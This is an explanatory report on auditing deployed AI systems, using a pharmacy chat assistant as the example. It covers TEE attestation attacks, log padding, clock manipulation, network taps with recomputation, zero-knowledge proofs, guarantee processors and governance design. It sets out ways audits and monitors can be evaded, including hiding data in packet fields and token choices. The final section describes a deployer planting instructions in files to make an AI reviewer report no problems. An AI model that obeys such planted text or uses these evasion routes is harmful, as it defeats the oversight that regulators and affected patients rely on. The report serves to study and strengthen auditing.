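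AMD also treats side channels as outside its threat model, according to *SNPeek*, its bulletin about a research tool that measures them. AMD's Zen 5 processors do hide some information that a malicious host could use. One feature conceals encrypted memory from the host's software, but TEE.fail gets around it with physical access.

Flaws in firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages a chip, can be worse. In 2026 researchers described Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that gives a malicious host full access to protected memory and lets it forge attestation reports. According to Tom's Hardware, the attack succeeded every time and needed no physical access.

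Manufacturers can often fix flaws of this kind. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* announces mitigations for a flaw that a malicious host could exploit. In August 2026 AMD even published a fix for a physical attack that it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) lists updates, released between November 2025 and April 2026, for several generations of server processor. The auditor can normally enforce an update by rejecting any attestation that shows older firmware.

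That check no longer works on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors, known as Milan. AMD gives each firmware version its own attestation key, so that someone who breaks an old version can't sign as a newer one. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, used software alone to extract the root secret from which the chip derives all these keys. With that secret, a dishonest owner can forge a report for any version, including the latest. Most of the fixes Shen and Qin propose would change the chip's design or its permanent code, so the safest course for an auditor is to refuse Milan machines.

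### False inputs, false clocks and power cuts

Even a perfect TEE depends on its host for data. Shen and Qin cite research in which a malicious host ran its own code inside a protected machine by supplying startup data that the measurement did not cover. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay written for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) suggests that gaps in the measurement may be the most likely way for these systems to fail. She points to feature flags and other settings that change what a program does. An auditor would miss such a change unless they had checked that the measurement covers every setting that matters.

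The pharmacy could also send the assistant conversations from invented customers. If it adds 100,000 harmless ones, the total doubles to 200,000 and the violation rate falls from 0.1% to 0.05%. An auditor who samples 1% of the conversations still has a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 100 violations, but if she examines a fixed sample of 1,000, her chance falls to 39%. The records accurately show conversations that took place, so she needs an outside count of real customers to detect the padding.

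The host may also control the clock. The pharmacy could set it wrong to move the conversation about halving a tablet outside the audited period, or to keep an expired threshold in force. The auditor can limit this without trusting the clock. If each record includes the latest value from a public beacon, the software can't have written the record before that value appeared. If the record reaches her server at 14:33, the software can't have written it after 14:33. Delaying the beacon values or the records only widens the gap between the two times, which the auditor can see.

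Physical access may also let a deployer defeat the counters that detect when an old copy of the records has been restored. *Hello Again* (2026) reports weaknesses in how Intel and AMD laptops use these counters, and says that the flaw on AMD machines does not depend on a fault in the memory chip that holds the counter. The research covers laptops and doesn't show that server counters have the same weaknesses. An auditor who keeps the latest record count herself doesn't have to rely on the counter.

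No TEE can stop its owner from shutting it off. *YAVIN* (2026), a design for secure memory, excludes denial-of-service attacks and describes this as a standard assumption. That is reasonable for a cloud service, because customers notice an outage and switch providers. But a pharmacy under audit may benefit from an outage, especially if it can answer customers from an unrecorded server while the TEE is off.

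The software could send the auditor a signed message every minute, even when there are no customers, so that she knows when it stopped. She still couldn't tell a faulty power supply from a deliberate shutdown. The audit therefore needs a rule that applies to both, such as keeping the assistant offline until the logger is running again.

### What if the hardware maker cheats?

Anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or who can certify a new key, can produce valid attestations without having the chip. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept, because a few companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA control the keys and certificates. These companies could forge an attestation that looks exactly like a real one.

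Intel has no obvious reason to help a pharmacy hide bad advice, but the risk is greater when a government is the deployer or has an interest in the result. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* suggests that a government could compel a manufacturer to disclose keys in secret, although its author calls this speculative. Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers based in one country would probably be unacceptable for international agreements. A problem also arises if a company runs its AI on chips it designed, since the deployer would then be vouching for its own hardware.

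Using hardware from two manufacturers can help with some guarantees. If Intel and AMD machines both record every conversation, a forged log from one will differ from an honest log from the other. But if both machines store the secret used for the random draw, the pharmacy needs to break only one of them to learn it.

### Revoking keys and registering machines

Once a manufacturer learns that someone has stolen a key, it can revoke the key, and auditors will then reject anything signed with it. But a pharmacy that has stolen a key from its own server won't report the theft, and if the manufacturer does revoke the key, the pharmacy can buy another server and repeat the attack.

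Registering machines makes a stolen key less useful. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes a system in which an organisation issues a certificate for each chip it controls. The auditor compares the chip identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation, and rejects the machine if they differ. The organisation can also revoke a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer. In tests on Intel hardware, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

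The design assumes that attackers can't reach the organisation's own machines. That assumption makes sense for a bank proving to its customers that a server is in its data centre. But if the pharmacy issues the certificates, they show only that the server belongs to the party under suspicion, so someone else has to certify the machine.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
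| TEE Anchor | Any organisation | Works if the auditor or an independent host issues the certificates |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Identifies the owner, which is no help if the owner is the deployer |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud companies | Suits a deployer that rents its servers |
| Proof of Cloud | Several organisations, which send people to check the machine | Independent of the deployer, but slow and expensive |

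A pharmacy could rent its servers from a large cloud company, whose staff have little reason to help it cheat. This protection depends on the cloud company having good security and honest employees, because the TEE.fail attack takes about 15 minutes. An AI company that owns its data centres doesn't have this option unless it moves the audit software elsewhere.

The auditor could instead visit the data centre, record the chip identifiers and issue the certificates herself. A key from a second-hand server would then be useless because that server's chip wouldn't be on her list. The pharmacy could still attack one of the registered servers after she leaves.

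### Seals, enclosures and nuclear inspectors

Inspections can catch a device that has to stay in place. Suppose the pharmacy has 50 servers, one of which contains such a device, and the auditor examines five at random each month. She has a 10% chance of finding it on each visit and about a 72% chance over a year. These odds don't apply to a key theft that takes 15 minutes, because by the time she arrives the device is gone and the server looks normal.

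A seal is more useful here because it shows whether someone opened the case between visits. If it is broken, the auditor can distrust every record made since she last found it intact. A tamper-responding enclosure goes further by erasing the secret keys as soon as its sensors detect an intrusion, so the intruder cannot steal them. Banks already use small security modules that work this way. For an AI server, the enclosure would have to surround both the processor and its memory, because the 2025 attacks exploit the connection between them. It would also have to let out a great deal of heat and allow for repairs. A false alarm would erase the keys and interrupt the audit.

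The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long kept surveillance cameras in nuclear facilities that the inspected state controls. The cameras sit in sealed housings that reveal attempts to open them, and they authenticate their images so that inspectors can detect substituted images. Inspectors return to check the seals and review the images.

The state can still remove a camera, as Iran did with 27 of them in June 2022. That left a gap in the IAEA's knowledge, but the agency knew about it and could report it. An audit can aim for the same result. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 ways to govern AI through hardware, Ansari (2026) argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in IAEA verification, rather than unbreakable hardware.

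The comparison is limited because the IAEA supplies and maintains its own cameras, which record the facility from the outside. In the pharmacy audit, the deployer buys the server, and the audit software shares a processor with the system it records. A small sealed computer that the auditor owns and installs, with the signing key and the record counter inside, would be a closer equivalent, though the pharmacy could still route conversations around it.

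Ansari describes a proposal to put a separate "guarantee processor" in a tamper-proof enclosure, where it would monitor all instructions and data going to and from an AI chip. Nobody yet knows how much this would slow the chip down, and the enclosure would be a single point of failure. Ansari discusses the design as a way to do on-chip metering, which he says still needs research and development. He cites an estimate that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

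### The MIRI essay's case for TEEs

Gloria Z recommends developing TEEs for AI governance despite knowing about all these attacks, mainly because TEEs can protect privacy. An auditor can require every conversation to pass through approved filters and logging software, and can check that this software is running without reading people's chats. Purely cryptographic proofs could also show which model produced an answer, but they slow the model down by several orders of magnitude.

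She also expects commercial demand to pay for much of the work. Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil have published designs for AI services that use TEEs to keep users' data private even from the company running the service. Like an auditor, these companies need reliable attestation and software that outsiders can inspect. But she acknowledges that they have less reason to defend against a deployer that attacks its own machines.

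Gloria Z considers hardware auditability the biggest problem. Outsiders can't check a chip's design, supply chain or manufacture, so they have to trust the maker. If an auditor were let into the factory, everyone else would still have to trust the auditor. She favours open chip designs, such as those from the OpenTitan and Caliptra projects, which anyone can examine. An open design still doesn't prove that the factory followed it.

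AMD's history supports her emphasis on review. Shen and Qin had to reverse-engineer the protection around the root secret on Milan because AMD had published nothing about it. They also mention that a joint review by AMD and Google found several vulnerabilities in the security processor's firmware, and that a researcher found more flaws after AMD released part of the code in 2023. These cases suggest that independent review finds faults, though they don't show how many remain.

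Gloria Z regards physical and side-channel attacks as fixable engineering problems, not fundamental limits. That may be true of future chips, but Intel says it can't update the memory encryption in the servers in use today. This is a strong reason not to let the whole audit depend on a TEE in the deployer's possession.

Even with better chips, a machine can run a second protected environment beside the approved one, and the attestation from the first does not reveal the second. She sees no settled solution to this problem. In her example, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs secretly uses 1% of its capacity. If each GPU performs 10^15 operations a second, the hidden share reaches 10^24 operations, the strict limit on training in a treaty that MIRI has proposed, in about 100 days. To detect the hidden work, inspectors would need other evidence, such as the data centre's power use and network traffic.

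## Designs that do not rely on the deployer's processors

An auditor who does not trust a TEE in the deployer's building can record the traffic on the building's cables and later have other machines repeat some of the work. Cankaya proposes this in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* for agreements between rival states, each of which expects the other to cheat if it can do so unnoticed. The proposal is a working draft in which Cankaya asks experts to find mistakes, and the complete system has not been built.

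### Recording everything and repeating a sample

If the pharmacy ran its assistant in its own data centre, the audit would go like this:

1. **Record.** Every network cable between the AI servers and the outside passes through a tap, a device that copies the traffic. The tap hashes the traffic in groups of packets without interpreting it, so one hash might cover the end of the advice to halve a tablet and the start of a file transfer.
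2. **Commit.** The tap sends only the hashes to the auditor. The pharmacy stores the traffic, along with a manifest that lists which hashes belong to which conversation.
3. **Challenge.** The auditor picks some hashes at random, now that the pharmacy can no longer change what they cover. She sends her choice down a one-way link to an isolated group of computers inside the data centre.
4. **Open.** The pharmacy gives those computers the traffic behind the chosen hashes, and they check that it matches.
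5. **Repeat.** The computers run the declared model on the customer's message again and compare the result with the recorded reply.
6. **Screen.** A program checks the conversation against the audit's rule. It could be another AI model that looks for dose advice.
7. **Release.** The computers compare their verdicts. If they agree, the auditor receives a minimal result, such as the hashes of any conversations that broke the rule.

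If the pharmacy can't produce traffic that matches a hash, it fails the challenge outright. If the repeated reply differs from the recorded one, the two sides investigate, because the pharmacy may have lied about its model or the equipment may have a fault.

An auditor can see what the assistant sent from the recorded traffic and rerun the conversations to establish which model wrote it. Rerunning them can also help expose hidden work, because servers fully occupied with the declared conversations had no time for others. An auditor who only wants to know how often customers get dose advice could skip the rerun and save most of the computing.

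The pharmacy stores the traffic, so the auditor can screen old conversations again with better software. A deployer that trains its assistant to evade the current detector can't test the assistant against later ones.

### The parts that someone still has to trust

No processor in this design needs the trust of both sides. Each side relies on some parts and has a way to check the rest:

| Part | Who relies on it | Why the other side can accept it |
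|---|---|---|
| Optical splitters and one-way links | Both | They contain no computing logic, so both sides can inspect them |
| Tap | Auditor | A splitter gives the deployer a copy of everything the tap sends, and it recalculates each hash |
| Relay that re-sends the hashes, to remove messages hidden in their timing or in the light signal | Deployer | A splitter lets the auditor's device compare what went in with what came out |
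| Small checking computers | Each side trusts its own, and a third party supplies another | No verdict leaves the isolated room unless they agree |
| Fast AI processors that repeat the work | Nobody | They receive the customer's message but not the recorded reply, so they can't just copy it |
| Guards, cameras and inspectors | Both | Inspectors from different backgrounds watch one another |

The last row is the weak point, because the taps are as exposed to the building's owner as a TEE would be. Someone has to make sure nobody moves a cable or swaps a device. The isolated room can also leak a little information. If the auditor's computer is programmed to disagree, she learns one bit from the missing verdict, so Cankaya suggests limiting how many such faults the two sides will tolerate.

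Much of this equipment protects the deployer's secrets from a hostile auditor. A regulator with a legal right to read sampled transcripts could drop the isolated room and keep only the taps.

### Hashing a data centre's traffic

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a detailed design for the recording step. The recording device usually sits just inside the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic, so the gateway could still alter a reply after the device records it and before it reaches the customer.

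The device also has to stop the servers from smuggling out the results of secret work. Network packets contain fields that can hold almost any number, so a server could hide a message in them. To prevent this, the device overwrites these fields with random numbers. If either side alone chose the numbers, it could also hide a message, so each side commits to a number, both reveal them, and the device combines the two. The device also holds packets for a few milliseconds and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries very little information.

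If each hash covers too little data, an auditor could use the hashes to read the AI's replies. AI services often send a reply one token at a time, and a model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. An auditor could hash every possible token in the standard packaging and look for matches. The researchers recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or covering about 100 packets with each hash.

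Storage is affordable even at a large scale. They estimate that a year of outgoing traffic from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would fill 1,260 petabytes of hard drives costing about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre. They assume a wasteful format of 200 bytes per token. In the same format, the pharmacy's 100,000 conversations of 500 tokens each would take up 10 gigabytes.

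With a log inside a TEE, the pharmacy can leave a conversation out of the record by sending it to a different server. The tap prevents this within the same building, because the reply still has to cross a tapped cable. It doesn't cover servers in other buildings, and Cankaya and colleagues leave the search for undeclared computers to others. As of April 2026 the device was a concept, and they expected a small team of engineers to need a few months for a demonstration.

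### Why a repeated calculation may not match

The random part of a model's word choice is easy to repeat if the pharmacy records the random numbers the model used, but rounding is harder to repeat.

Processors round after each step, so the order of additions can change the result. A processor that keeps four digits rounds 1,000 + 0.4 to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. The order of additions on a GPU depends on the chip, the software and how many requests it processes together. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice.

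The simplest answer is to accept a repeated result if it is within a set tolerance of the original. Choosing the tolerance poses the same problem as choosing an anomaly threshold. Honest deployers fail if it is too tight, but a deployer has room to cheat if it is too loose, for example by choosing among the acceptable words to spell out a hidden message.

Cankaya and colleagues estimate how much data a dishonest deployer could still hide in its replies. Earlier research on one model implies about 0.1 bits per token when the false-alarm rate is one in 10,000. With that much hidden in each token, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens a second could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the deployer controls every reply and runs every GPU at full capacity.

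The alternative is to repeat the computation exactly. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the deployer records the chip type, the model's exact weights, the software, how it splits work between chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while the service runs. Cankaya has built a program that reproduces the GPU's order of additions for a model with 4 billion parameters, but it is an unoptimised proof of concept.

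Exact repetition removes the need to tolerate rounding differences, but the audit must still allow for hardware faults. Cankaya and colleagues calculate from published training data that a cluster of 200,000 GPUs would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A deployer could pass off a few deliberate mismatches as failures, so the two sides have to agree on how many mismatches will trigger an investigation.

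### ReplayAudit: repeating parts of a training run

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, built and tested a system that combines sealed records with selective recomputation. It covers fine-tuning, in which a customer pays a company to train an existing model further on the customer's data. The company could save money by skipping steps, or it could use the wrong settings and report false figures.

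During training, the company commits to a record of each step, including the model's error and the size of the change to its weights. It also saves complete checkpoints at intervals. After the company has sealed the records, the auditor draws a sample of steps to check. For each one, she loads the last checkpoint before it, repeats the training up to that step, which may mean repeating several steps, and compares the results with the records.

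The auditor combines random sampling with anomaly scores to choose which steps to check. She ranks the steps by how unusual their reported figures are, takes about 80% of her sample from the top 15%, and draws the rest from the remaining steps. An unusual figure only makes a step more likely to be checked, and whether the step passes depends on the result of repeating it.

In the main demonstration, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted a false error figure, a false weight-change figure and a skipped update in separate steps. The auditor drew ten steps to repeat. The first seven passed, but the eighth failed because the record gave the weight change as zero and repeating the step gave about 0.085. The audit stopped there, after 145 seconds, while the training itself had taken 363 seconds. Separate checks aimed at the other two altered steps caught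 both.

They then measured whether the anomaly scores reduced the work of an audit compared with plain random sampling. For each kind of cheating, they calculated how many steps an auditor would have to check for a 90% chance of selecting at least one bad step, and timed audits of that size on an honest run of a smaller model.

| Cheating in a run of 100 steps | Steps to check, plain random sampling | Steps to check, using anomaly scores | Change in audit time |
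|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate four times too high in 5 steps | 37 | 12 | −49% |
| Learning rate four times too high in 10 steps | 20 | 6 | −67% |
| 5 skipped updates | 37 | 46 | +38% |

None of the skipped updates ranked in the top 15%, so the auditor wasted 15 of her 46 checks there. The savings are also optimistic, because the researchers used their knowledge of the planted steps to set the sample sizes. A real auditor wouldn't know which kind of cheating to expect. The company reports the figures behind the scores and could smooth them to make bad steps look ordinary.

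Xia and colleagues require exact matches because a tolerance would let small deviations accumulate over a training run. In a separate test on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, their system reproduced all 2,100 steps exactly. This required matching hardware and software. Recording a repeatable run made training the 7-billion-parameter model 13% to 50% slower, depending on the length of the texts. Almost all of the slowdown came from forcing the GPU to calculate in a fixed order.

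ReplayAudit also gives the auditor the model and the training data in readable form. A customer checking its own order may not mind this, but for an audit of live conversations, the pharmacy would need the isolated room or another way to protect its patients' privacy.

### What a zero-knowledge proof would add

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. The pharmacy could commit to a model and a message, then prove that the model produced the recorded reply to that message. The auditor would check the proof on her own computer without needing access to the patient's conversation. Cankaya would replace the isolated room with such proofs if the computation they require falls far enough.

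Producing these proofs takes a lot of computation. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system from 2024 that needed 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that speed, proving a 1% sample of the pharmacy's conversations would occupy one GPU for about nine days.

This is practical for a large service because the number of proofs needed depends on the confidence the auditor wants, and hardly at all on how many requests the service handles. Cankaya calculates that 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If the auditor chose the requests at random and every proof succeeded, she could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests departed from what the deployer claimed. Those 100 GPUs would be 0.05% of a service with 200,000. Cankaya estimates that a model 100 times larger would need ten times as many GPUs for proofs,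 but this assumes that a trend measured on models of up to 13 billion parameters continues.

Rounding is a problem here too, because these proofs work with whole numbers and the proven result can differ slightly from the one the GPU gave the customer. The auditor again needs a tolerance, unless the proof also reproduces the GPU's order of additions, which is an unsolved problem.

### A valid proof about the wrong thing

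Even a perfect proof covers only the statement someone chose to prove. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows how a company can exploit this limit when it sees the auditor's test data before committing to its model.

In one example, an insurer wants to deny claims but has to prove that its model is accurate. The insurer puts the auditor's test cases into its training data with the correct answers. It also adds slightly altered copies of each case, all marked "deny", and then trains a decision tree in the normal way. The tree memorises the test cases and denies almost everything else. The insurer can still truthfully prove that it followed the training procedure and that the model is accurate on the test cases.

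In one experiment, a model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on new cases from the same source. A similar attack made models look almost perfectly fair in the audit, though they were almost completely unfair in use. Comparing the training data with the audit data didn't reliably reveal the attack, because the company could add extra copies of the audit cases until a standard statistical test found no difference.

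Luck and colleagues then examined nine published schemes for certifying models with cryptographic proofs. Three were vulnerable, three more would be if they used public test data, and three resisted the attack. The proofs were mathematically sound in every case, and the vulnerabilities arose because what the schemes proved differed from what an auditor would want to know.

The remedy is to commit to the model first, then draw fresh test data, then prove the result. With 10,000 fresh cases, an auditor could pass any model whose measured error is at most two percentage points above the limit, and have no more than a one in 1,000 chance of passing a model whose true error is more than four points above it. This doesn't work for proofs that a company protected the privacy of its training data, because the company chooses that data itself.

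Most of the experiments used decision trees, with some preliminary tests on neural networks and none on large language models. The lesson about timing still applies to the pharmacy. The auditor would learn little about the assistant's answers to customers from a proof that it obeyed the dose rule on a published list of questions.

### A guarantee processor beside every chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes building the auditor's checks into new hardware. Its design, FlexHEG, uses a separate guarantee processor that monitors everything going into and out of an AI chip, and can encrypt and sign what it records. This is the source of the guarantee processor described in Ansari's review.

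If the tamper-proof enclosure detects an intrusion, it can permanently disable the AI chip as well as erase the secret keys. This tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. The guarantee processor could also block the chip unless it receives a software update every few months, which would keep its rules and security fixes current.

In the pharmacy audit, the guarantee processor could hold the signing key, the counter and the threshold, and refuse to run the assistant without the approved logger. The pharmacy couldn't avoid these controls by changing the machine's software, but it could buy an ordinary chip instead. Petrie and colleagues accept that FlexHEG could govern only the most demanding AI systems, because people will always have access to some chips without it. A pharmacy's chat assistant is probably small enough to run on such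 chips.

The two proposals differ on whether rivals can ever trust the same chip. Petrie and colleagues think rivals could if the design were open and all parties monitored the factories. Cankaya would give this research low priority. He points out that arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A factory can also sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which leaves the circuit layout looking normal. His objection is strong for rival states but weaker for a pharmacy and a regulator that both trust the same manufacturer.

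Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that development could take several years and that early versions might have to compromise on security. As a first step, they suggested adapting existing network cards and protecting servers with locks, seals and cameras.

An auditor could also combine designs. For example, a zero-knowledge proof can't show that the pharmacy committed to every conversation, but a tap could supply the missing commitments.

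| | TEE records | Taps with recomputation | Zero-knowledge proofs | Guarantee processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted party** | The chip maker and whoever guards the server | Each side's own computer, the people guarding the site, and optical parts that both can inspect | No hardware for the proof itself, but someone must vouch for the records it covers | The makers of the processor and enclosure, and whoever approves updates |
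| **Completeness** | Only conversations that pass through the TEE | Everything on the tapped cables, but nothing at other sites | None without another source of records | All work on equipped chips, but none on others |
| **Confidentiality** | Good while the hardware holds | The auditor gets hashes and verdicts, if the isolated room doesn't leak | Strongest, though most systems reveal the model's architecture | Good while the enclosure holds |
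| **Cost** | 3% to 15% less output in one test on a protected GPU | Cankaya aims for under 10% of the price of the AI hardware, ideally under 1% | About 13 GPU-minutes per pass of a 13-billion-parameter model | Unknown, but every chip needs new hardware |
| **Readiness** | Hardware on sale in 2026, but no published system combines all the audit functions | Tap still a concept in April 2026 | Demonstrated on a 13-billion-parameter model in 2024 | Several years from use, as of April 2025 |

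## Who sets the rules and judges the cases

A TEE can prove that the pharmacy's software used a sampling rate of 1% and a threshold of 0.60, but people have to choose those numbers. They also have to define a violation, approve new code, judge the selected conversations and decide what happens when a record is missing. Each decision could belong to one party or require the pharmacy and the auditor to agree.

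| Decision | Deployer alone | Auditor alone | Regulator alone | Deployer and auditor jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Can word the rule so that awkward replies comply | Can widen or narrow the rule after seeing the cases | Same rule for every company, but perhaps too general to settle a particular reply | Precise, but either side can stall |
| Sampling rate | Can keep it low to save money | Can read more private chats than she needs, or too few to save herself work | Can set a minimum, which may suit few companies well | The deployer can bargain it down |
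| Threshold | Can raise it until the flags stop | Can set it without testing it | Slow to react when the model changes | The deployer can refuse a stricter one |
| New code | Can install a logger that skips violations | Can install one that copies every transcript | May lack the staff to review it quickly | Neither can act alone, but either can block a repair |
| Judging the cases | Can excuse its own violations | May be lenient with a paying client | Needs no fee from the deployer, but a state body then reads private chats | Disagreements need a third reviewer |
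| Missing or failed records | Can call every loss an accident | Can excuse a client or punish an honest fault | Can apply one rule to everyone, but slowly | Works if they agree on the rule beforehand |

deVadoss divides the work among several parties. The deployer declares its configuration and its mix of traffic, and an independent party draws the sample. The regulator limits the risk of wrongly certifying a bad system across all of the company's products. It also decides which groups of users need their own guarantee, and the deployer pays for the larger samples.

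In the pharmacy audit, a regulator could write the general rule on dose advice and set a minimum sampling rate. Before the audit period starts, the pharmacy and the auditor could agree on how the rule applies to specific examples, such as whether "half a tablet should be fine" counts as advice. The auditor could raise the sampling rate, but only up to a fixed limit, because every extra transcript exposes a patient's medical details. She could also set the anomaly threshold, within the regulator's limit on false alarms.

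This arrangement still depends on a competent auditor. The regulator could re-examine a random sample of her cases, which would help expose a careless auditor or one who favours her client.

### Approving new code

Whoever controls the code can undo every other safeguard, so approving the code is the decision that most needs two signatures. Requiring both the pharmacy and the auditor to sign stops the pharmacy from installing a rigged logger and the auditor from installing spyware. Publishing the source code lets outsiders look for mistakes that both missed. These measures help little if the auditor signs whatever the pharmacy sends her and nobody else reviews the code.

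Approval of new audit software has to identify the exact version. In a hypothetical case from Zhao, a company claims that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent's chat window recorded a user's confirmation of one email, but the server that issues permissions had no record of a permission for it. The company's policy required a permission naming the recipient and the attachment, so Zhao counts the email as a violation. An approval of audit software should similarly name the program's hash, and someone other than the pharmacy should keep the record.

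Urgent security repairs may not be able to wait for joint approval. A temporary threshold does limited damage because the software still records every score, but temporary code could falsify the records. It would be safer to take the assistant offline until both parties sign, or to let an on-call regulator sign for an auditor who can't be reached.

### A sealed audit with a lenient judge

The result of a sealed audit still depends on who judges the sampled conversations. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant breaks the rule in 10% of conversations. In a sample of 400, an honest reviewer would find about 40 violations, far more than the 11 that deVadoss's test allows.

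Now suppose the pharmacy employs the reviewer and she excuses four violations in five. She then reports about eight violations, and the assistant passes roughly 89% of the time. The draw, the commitment and the signatures are all genuine, so the remedy has to be an independent reviewer, as deVadoss concedes.

An independent reviewer can still make mistakes, so the auditor could mix in cases that specialists have already judged and measure how many violations the reviewer misses. Two reviewers could also read the same cases separately, with a third settling disagreements. The pharmacy should be able to contest a finding, but it shouldn't choose who hears the appeal.

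### Charging a deployer for misdescribing its traffic

A random sample of real conversations reflects the real mix of questions. An auditor who tests a system before launch has to rely on the deployer's description of that mix, and the deployer can distort that description.

Suppose half the pharmacy's conversations are routine, with a failure rate of 1%, and half are about medicines, with a failure rate of 9%. The overall failure rate is 5%. If the pharmacy declares that 80% are routine, the auditor tests mostly routine conversations and measures a failure rate of 2.6%.

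deVadoss proposes a penalty based on the traffic that later arrives. For each conversation, the regulator calculates

score = sum over all types of (declared share − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 for the type that arrived and 0 for every other type. The deployer pays the average score multiplied by a penalty weight, λ.

| | Honest declaration | False declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Declared routine / medicine | 50% / 50% | 80% / 20% |
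| Failure rate in the audit | 5% | 2.6% |
| Score when a routine question arrives | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Score when a medicine question arrives | 0.50 | 1.28 |
| Average score on the real traffic | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Reporting the true mix always gives the lowest average score. But no finite penalty guarantees complete honesty, because small lies can still bring a net gain. The gain shrinks in proportion to the lie while the extra penalty shrinks with its square, so a lie one-tenth as large brings about a tenth of the gain but only a hundredth of the extra penalty.

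The penalty does limit how much failure a deployer can hide. If passing the audit is worth V to a deployer with C types of traffic, and the deployer chooses its most profitable declaration, then

true failure rate − declared failure rate ≤ ½ × (highest rate − lowest rate) × √(C × V/λ).

For the pharmacy, with two types and rates of 9% and 1%, a penalty weight of 20 times V limits the hidden failure to about 1.3 percentage points. Halving that limit would require a penalty weight four times as large.

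deVadoss simulated 500 invented deployments, 421 of which failed more often than the rules allowed. With no penalty, those 421 passed 46% of the time on average. With a penalty weight of ten times V, they passed 0.2% of the time, about the same as if every deployer had told the truth. These deployers could lie only by exaggerating their easy traffic, and the simulation used no real companies.

As written, the penalty also falls on honest deployers. At a weight of 20 times V, the honest pharmacy would pay 0.50 × 20V, or ten times what passing is worth, so it would do better not to apply. A regulator could fix this by subtracting the score that the observed mix would have earned as a forecast. The pharmacy would then pay almost nothing for an honest forecast and would have the same incentive to tell the truth.

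The regulator must be able to observe the real traffic, and deVadoss suggests doing so at cloud platforms and app stores. Someone also has to sort the conversations into types, and the pharmacy could cheat if it did the sorting itself. An honest forecast can also turn out wrong. If a drug recall brings thousands of medicine questions, the pharmacy is penalized for a change it neither hid nor caused.

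### An AI reviewer inside a TEE

Independent review means that an outsider reads private conversations. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, proposes giving the job to an AI model inside a TEE, which reads the data and gives the auditor only very short answers. In the pharmacy audit, it would work like this:

1. The pharmacy hashes every file and signs the list of hashes, so it can't change a file during the audit.
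2. The auditor checks the TEE's attestation and sends a question, such as whether the assistant ever advises changing a dose.
3. The AI reviewer lists, searches and reads the files through a restricted connection to the pharmacy's system.
4. It answers "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and the software blocks any other output.
5. The software signs the answer and encrypts the full reasoning so that only the pharmacy can read it, in case the pharmacy later has to defend itself.

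An answer with four possible values reveals at most two bits of information. Rowstron suggests a limit of about 40 questions, which caps the leak at 80 bits per session. That is too little to extract a 256-bit secret key, though four sessions could be enough. The cap does little to protect an individual's privacy, because one answer is enough to reveal whether a named customer takes antidepressants. Rowstron suggests that the data's owner could approve each question first, which would help but would also let a deployer refuse awkward questions.

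He tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers. The AI reviewer judged whether the code implemented the paper, and whether there was good evidence that the code had produced the paper's results. It answered "yes" to the first question for 18 papers and to the second for 19. When Rowstron paired each codebase with a randomly chosen wrong paper, the reviewer correctly answered "no" to both questions every time. This was an easy test, since the wrong code is much easier to spot than a subtle violation.

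The other three questions were about the code alone: whether it seemed complete and tested, how good it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Pairing the code with the wrong paper should not have changed these answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron considers these borderline cases. An auditor would still have trouble defending a finding that might change if she reran the review.

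Rowstron also compared the AI reviewer's answers with those of a coding tool that had full access to the files. The tool agreed on the first two questions for all 21 papers but disagreed on 11 of the other 63 answers. In one case, the AI reviewer judged a codebase complete, while the coding tool found only empty source files. Nobody checked every answer by hand, and the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy because the tool used the same Gemini model and could read the AI reviewer's verdicts.

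Rowstron emulated the TEE on an ordinary computer, so the experiment did not test the privacy protection on real hardware. The Gemini model ran on Google's servers, so Google received the data that the reviewer read. A smaller model could run entirely inside a TEE, but he did not measure how accurately it would judge. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes and used 23 to 54 questions. A limit of 40 questions per audit would have cut seven of the 21 audits short.

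A deployer could also hide instructions in its files telling the AI reviewer to report no problems. Rowstron accepts that his system can't prevent this. The system keeps a signed record of everything the reviewer read, so an investigator could later prove the attempt. However, the deployer holds that record, and the auditor would need a legal right to demand it.

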